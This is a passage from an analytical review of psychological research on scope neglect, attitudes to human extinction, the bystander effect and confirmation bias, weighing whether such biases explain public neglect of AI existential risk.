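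Psychologists have explained scope neglect in several ways. Kahneman and colleagues thought that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds adds a little to the payment but doesn't multiply it. Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of doing something good, and pay only enough to get it. Harrison suggested that they have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whenever they are asked about the subject.

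Many economists suspected that the surveys were at fault. The bird study was part of a dispute about contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask what people would pay for things that nobody sells. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use such a survey to put a price on the damage, and it paid for research into whether the method worked. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in the study's 2010 edition that the team had chosen its questions without guidance from Exxon, but William Desvousges recalled in the same volume that they had picked from a list of ideas Exxon sent them. Desvousges also wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test easily and was surprised when it didn't.

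Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found several weaknesses in the bird study. People filled in the questionnaire by themselves in Atlanta shopping malls, and many of them were young. The questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who noticed the percentages had little reason to pay more for the larger numbers. The median answer was $25 in every group, and a few very large answers strongly affected the averages. With the extreme answers trimmed, payments rose with the share of birds saved, though not consistently from one group to the next. Carson still counted the study as evidence of scope neglect.

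Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122. Carson showed that without the two highest answers they became $54, $62 and $88, which is the expected order. But he chose which answers to drop after seeing the data, and each group had only about 30 people.

Carson had a stronger case against another of the chapter's examples, in which people in Toronto would supposedly pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one region. He checked Kahneman's original graph and found that the difference was about 50%, and that nobody had published a statistical test of it. He also found more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different amounts, although critics of the method had said that hardly any existed. Only four of the 22 studies in his review failed to find that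 people would pay more for larger amounts.

This still doesn't show that people respond to size as strongly as they should. Burrows, in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, distinguishes between payments that rise with scope and payments that rise "adequately". The drinking-water study passes the easier test, because people did pay more to remove the larger risk. It is harder to say whether paying four times as much was adequate. Paying in proportion would have cost each person about $2,300, which many couldn't afford, and a person may reasonably care less about the 200,000th bird than about the first. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, showed that the expected result depends heavily on assumptions about people's preferences. The dispute continued after the chapter was published. An OECD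 review reports that the economist Jerry Hausman was still calling contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012.

Boyle also objected that people in the bird study saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare what is on offer. Scope neglect may therefore disappear when someone sees a small disaster and a large one side by side. But people usually hear about dangers one at a time, so the experiments may be realistic in this respect. They give good reason to think that people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of deaths, but they don't show how people think about everyone dying.

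### "A different mode of thinking"

The worst disasters in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. Yudkowsky also suspects that much larger death tolls, and especially the end of humanity, "trigger a different mode of thinking". People would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris, or by a doctor telling them that their child has cancer, yet they discuss human extinction calmly, although it would kill the child and everyone in Paris. He thinks this is because people respond to the description of an event rather than the event itself. The words "end of the world" remind them of myths and films, where deaths aren't really bad and a sad ending is a matter of taste.

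This is a stronger claim than scope neglect, which implies only that extinction would seem about as bad as a somewhat smaller disaster. Yudkowsky had only anecdotes to support it, but two groups of researchers have since done experiments on how people think about extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes:

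- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked them whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. The difference in deaths is four times as large between A and B. But humanity could recover from B and not from C, so someone who cares mainly about the future should choose the gap between B and C. Parfit did, though he expected most people to disagree. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the gap between B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

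They tested 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and gave some of them a different version of the outcomes. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked A best and C worst:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
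| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Chance could explain the small difference between the American results for the sterility and standard versions. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version, and 77% did when survival led to a utopia. The researchers also recruited people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the standard version after giving the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

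Most people's standard answer isn't scope neglect, because 80% of humanity is four times as many people as the remaining 20%. It also counts against the idea that deaths stop mattering when everyone dies. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people thought mostly about the victims, and that this partly explains why more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and respondents rated the need to prevent it 6 out of 7 on average.

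*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers. Between 66% and 70% of people in its American and Chinese samples said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 6.5% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Some people evidently do say that humanity may not deserve to survive, but they seem to be a small minority. The claim about calmness remains untested, since neither group of researchers compared how people feel or reason about extinction with how they react to the loss of a city or a child.

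Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction was. The median estimate for this century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 people in China, though the difference could be due to chance. In a recent survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, the median was 6%. This counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion, based on the availability heuristic, that people underestimate the risk. But the estimates aren't very stable. The median was 12% in one of the later experiments, and in an older study by other researchers only 3.1% of people expected extinction within 100 years.

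### Bias or values?

Although people thought extinction fairly likely, most didn't want to make preventing it society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, and the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. When another 251 Americans ranked eight problems by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to an average of 400 million deaths, more than six times the toll of the Second World War, and a 30% chance amounts to 2.4 billion.

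In one of two attempts to change these priorities, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They first asked half of them the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that people hadn't fully taken its size into account until they had something to compare it with. But it made no real difference to how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and five other problems, including healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

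In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. One example was a volcano that would probably not erupt but could kill thousands if it did. Although 85% of the trained group got at least two of three practice problems right, their priorities were practically identical to those of the untrained group (−0.69 and −0.68). The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for the untrained group, so more of the trained group thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

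Yudkowsky blames such errors on not knowing how to do better, but these people learned a better method, at least by his standards, and it didn't change their priorities. They may not have known how to apply it to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or their priorities may not have depended on such calculations. Coleman and colleagues admit that they didn't properly measure how much more people care about those alive now than about future generations. They also didn't ask how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk, and someone who thinks it would achieve very little can put hospitals first without making a mistake.

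Schubert and colleagues have better evidence that people overlook something. A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and half of the British sample and most of the American one still disagreed. The utopia version is weaker evidence of bias because it changed what was at stake, which should change a sensible person's answer. Many people also seem unsure of a premise that Parfit's conclusion usually relies on, that the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When asked about this, the Americans in the separate survey gave an average answer of 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. Someone who rejects that premise disagrees with Parfit about ethics,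 and psychology can't show that they are wrong.

When Coleman and colleagues asked their first American sample about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But 71% also said that extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was before it deserved that priority, so at least a third of the sample gave both answers. This may be partly because people often agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. But the two answers contradict each other whatever one thinks about future generations, so values alone can't easily explain the result.

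## Bias as an explanation for the neglect of AI risk

People sometimes ask Yudkowsky why, if an existential risk is real, so few people are doing anything about it. He offers several possible answers, most of them drawn from the errors described so far. For example, people can't remember any past extinctions, and they may find it easier to feel that they have done some good by giving to other charities. Another answer, from social psychology, is that people may be glancing around to see whether anyone else is alarmed while trying to appear calm themselves.

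### The bystander effect

The bystander effect is people's tendency to be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

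If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one of them would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). In Latané and Darley's experiment, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

Psychologists usually explain this by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less need to act because somebody else could, and by pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A second experiment, described by Barleben and O'Mahony in *Bystander Effect*, helps to separate the two. Students sat in separate rooms and heard someone on an intercom apparently having an epileptic seizure. They couldn't tell how anyone else was reacting, so nobody's calm could have misled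 them. Yet 85% helped when they seemed to be the only witness and only 31% when there seemed to be five, which points to diffusion of responsibility. The smoke, by contrast, threatened the students themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks only pluralistic ignorance explains why they stayed.

The bystander effect has held up fairly well. In a 1981 review that Barleben and O'Mahony summarise, people who were alone helped more often in 48 of 56 comparisons. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous. In an experiment by Fischer, described in the magazine The Psychologist, a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who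 were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise an emergency more quickly and clearly when it is dangerous. But *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using street cameras, cites a study in which danger made no difference to how often bystanders stepped in.

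The street cameras also show that victims usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10%. Most bystanders did nothing, as the bystander effect would suggest (on average, fewer than four of 16 stepped in), but a larger crowd was still more likely to include someone who acted.

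As a case of the bystander effect, AI risk is more like the smoke than the street fight, because the signs are ambiguous and no victim is visible. But one person's report is enough to deal with smoke, and among billions of people someone is almost certain to speak up about AI, as Yudkowsky did long ago. The bystander effect could explain why the first warnings came late, but it less obviously explains why people who have heard them do so little.

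### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay. He observed that smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, yet people who would sit through smoke will get up for an alarm. He concluded that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody worries about looking foolish. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign of its approach, and that anyone who waited for agreement before working on safety would wait too long. His historical examples included Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

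Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm also rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. The evidence is thin, since the psychologist who ran the rerun never wrote it up, but it suggests that people often need an authority, such as a fire warden, as well as an alarm before they will move.

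Grace also asked whether the groups in the smoke experiment had made a mistake. There was no fire, so those who stayed were right. People may be too jumpy when they are alone, and three people who each find the smoke doubtful have more evidence than one. It is also reasonable to take some reassurance from two calm companions, so the 10% figure is the weakest evidence of error. But the students' explanations give some reason to doubt their judgement. Many of those who stayed had decided that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

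Grace thought groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering seems to have spread this way, from a few people to many, without a single event that settled the matter. She added that people often enjoy being worried, especially when a worry shows which side they are on, and that leaving a room takes some courage only for the first person, since later ones are joining a group. Grace still thought people probably lean towards doing too little. She suggested discussing worries in small groups first and agreeing in advance which measurable developments in AI should prompt action.

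### From bias to neglect

In one survey, Yampolskiy attributes people's doubts that AI is dangerous partly to optimism bias, which is thinking that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself, and partly to confirmation bias. Following Baum, he adds that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. He doesn't show that sceptics have these biases more than other people do. Another survey, which he wrote with Vemir Ambartsoumean in 2023, sorts sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are mistaken. Both surveys also answer many of the objections on their merits.

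The argument behind such explanations has four steps:

1. AI seriously endangers humanity.
2. People are doing much less about it than the danger warrants.
3. Known biases make people do too little about dangers like this one.
4. Bias therefore explains why they do so little.

Psychology can support only the third step, and the support is mixed. People also overestimate rare causes of death, and their median estimate of extinction risk was close to the experts'. The first step depends on how AI systems work and what their developers do. Yampolskiy calls the danger "undeniable" and thinks it is hard for a sharp mind to read the best literature and remain unconvinced. His explanation therefore starts by assuming what sceptics dispute. He is also inconsistent about expert opinion. He criticises sceptics for doubting the consensus among AI safety researchers, but when they reply that most AI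 researchers aren't worried, he says facts aren't decided by a vote.

Bias can still make other people's calm less informative. If your neighbours would look calm whether or not there was a fire, you can't infer much from their calm. That removes a reason to think you are safe, but it isn't evidence of a fire, so you would still have to look for one.

### The chapter's warning

Yudkowsky expected people to misuse his chapter and uses research on confirmation bias to explain how. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and let them test other sets of three until they felt sure what the rule was. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce that rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% of people found it. Testing 1-2-7, which breaks the guessed rule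 but fits the real one, would have shown them their mistake.

The bias is stronger when people care about the answer. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Even when asked to be objective, students with strong views rated the arguments on their own side more favourably. They also spent more effort attacking the opposing arguments, which is called disconfirmation bias. Reading a balanced set of arguments moved the two sides further apart. These effects were stronger in students who knew more about politics, because they could find more to say against opposing arguments.

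Learning about biases also gives readers more ways to attack arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky calls this "dangerous knowledge", and says he avoids discussing overconfidence unless he has already warned people about confirmation bias. He wants them to check their own side's arguments as hard as the other side's. He also tells them to show that an opponent has made factual errors before mentioning psychology, since any uncomfortable truth will resemble some bias. For instance, a critic could call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive, but that wouldn't tell anyone how often asteroids hit the Earth. Yampolskiy does the opposite, describing the types of sceptic and their motives before their arguments.

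The same bias can affect scientists who assess risks, if they look harder for mistakes in equations that give an unwelcome answer. Yudkowsky saw no good institutional remedy. He thought that if suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, no scientist would ever suggest one again.

Later research is more encouraging about the effects of balanced arguments. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for cases in which opposing evidence hardened people's views, and found none in three survey experiments. Kestin and Soares (2026) ran a small test involving AI, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked an audience at Harvard how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The audience was surveyed before and after an event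 where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections.

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved more partly because people chose between broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Initial estimates didn't predict who would change, whereas polarization would have made the doubters more doubtful. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The experts may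 have been better at resisting arguments, as Taber and Lodge would predict, or they may have heard the speaker's arguments before.

### Other explanations

Bias can explain fear of AI as easily as indifference to it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that vivid news of disasters makes people think the world is more dangerous than it is, and he regarded fears of an AI takeover as exaggerated. Writers also cite films to explain both fear and indifference. Critics blame films for "Terminator-like fantasies", Yudkowsky worries that films about somebody saving the world make people complacent, and Yampolskiy thinks that researchers avoid the subject because it reminds them of Hollywood. All three effects may be real, but without measurements of their size, nobody can say which way films push opinion overall.

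In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

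Koçak and colleagues don't try to explain why the speakers hold their views, so bias may still influence the forecasts. The guests on one podcast are also a poor guide to what the public thinks. But LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how AI will develop, and people can argue about that without deciding whether either man is biased.

Even if the danger is real and the response too small, the cause may not be errors of judgement. Yampolskiy himself emphasises conflicts of interest. People whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI have reasons to play down its dangers, much as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. Some may have persuaded themselves that AI is safe, while others may understand the risk and keep quiet. Yampolskiy admits that he has a conflict of interest too, since he would benefit if AI safety research flourished. He suggests asking scientists from other fields to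 act as a jury. But conflicts of interest can't explain why people with no stake in the industry do little.

Free riding might also explain the neglect of AI risk. Everyone benefits from safer AI, including those who contributed nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. A company that slows down to test its systems also risks losing business to one that doesn't. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but a free rider may judge the danger correctly, in which case teaching them about biases won't help. Other people may have different priorities. Coleman and colleagues found that many people who thought extinction fairly likely still put healthcare and poverty first.

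These explanations predict somewhat different behavior. If pluralistic ignorance is the problem, people should hide their worries but start to act once they learn that others share them. If the problem is free riding or competing priorities, people can openly say they are worried and still do little.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

Americans do say they are worried. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly found that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, though it asks about AI in daily life, not extinction.

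Telling a pollster that you are concerned takes little effort, and people often agree with statements that they don't act on. Even so, these results count against the idea that the public is keeping quiet to avoid embarrassment. They fit better with free riding, competing priorities, or doubt that ordinary people can do anything useful. They also support Grace's view that concern can spread without a fire alarm, though people may still underestimate how many others are concerned.

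Politicians haven't ignored the subject either. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require developers to have the most advanced AI evaluated before deploying it, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Whether this amounts to neglect depends on how large the risk is and how much such bills would reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could reasonably consider the bills enough, while someone who shares Soares's estimate of more than 90% would consider them far from enough.
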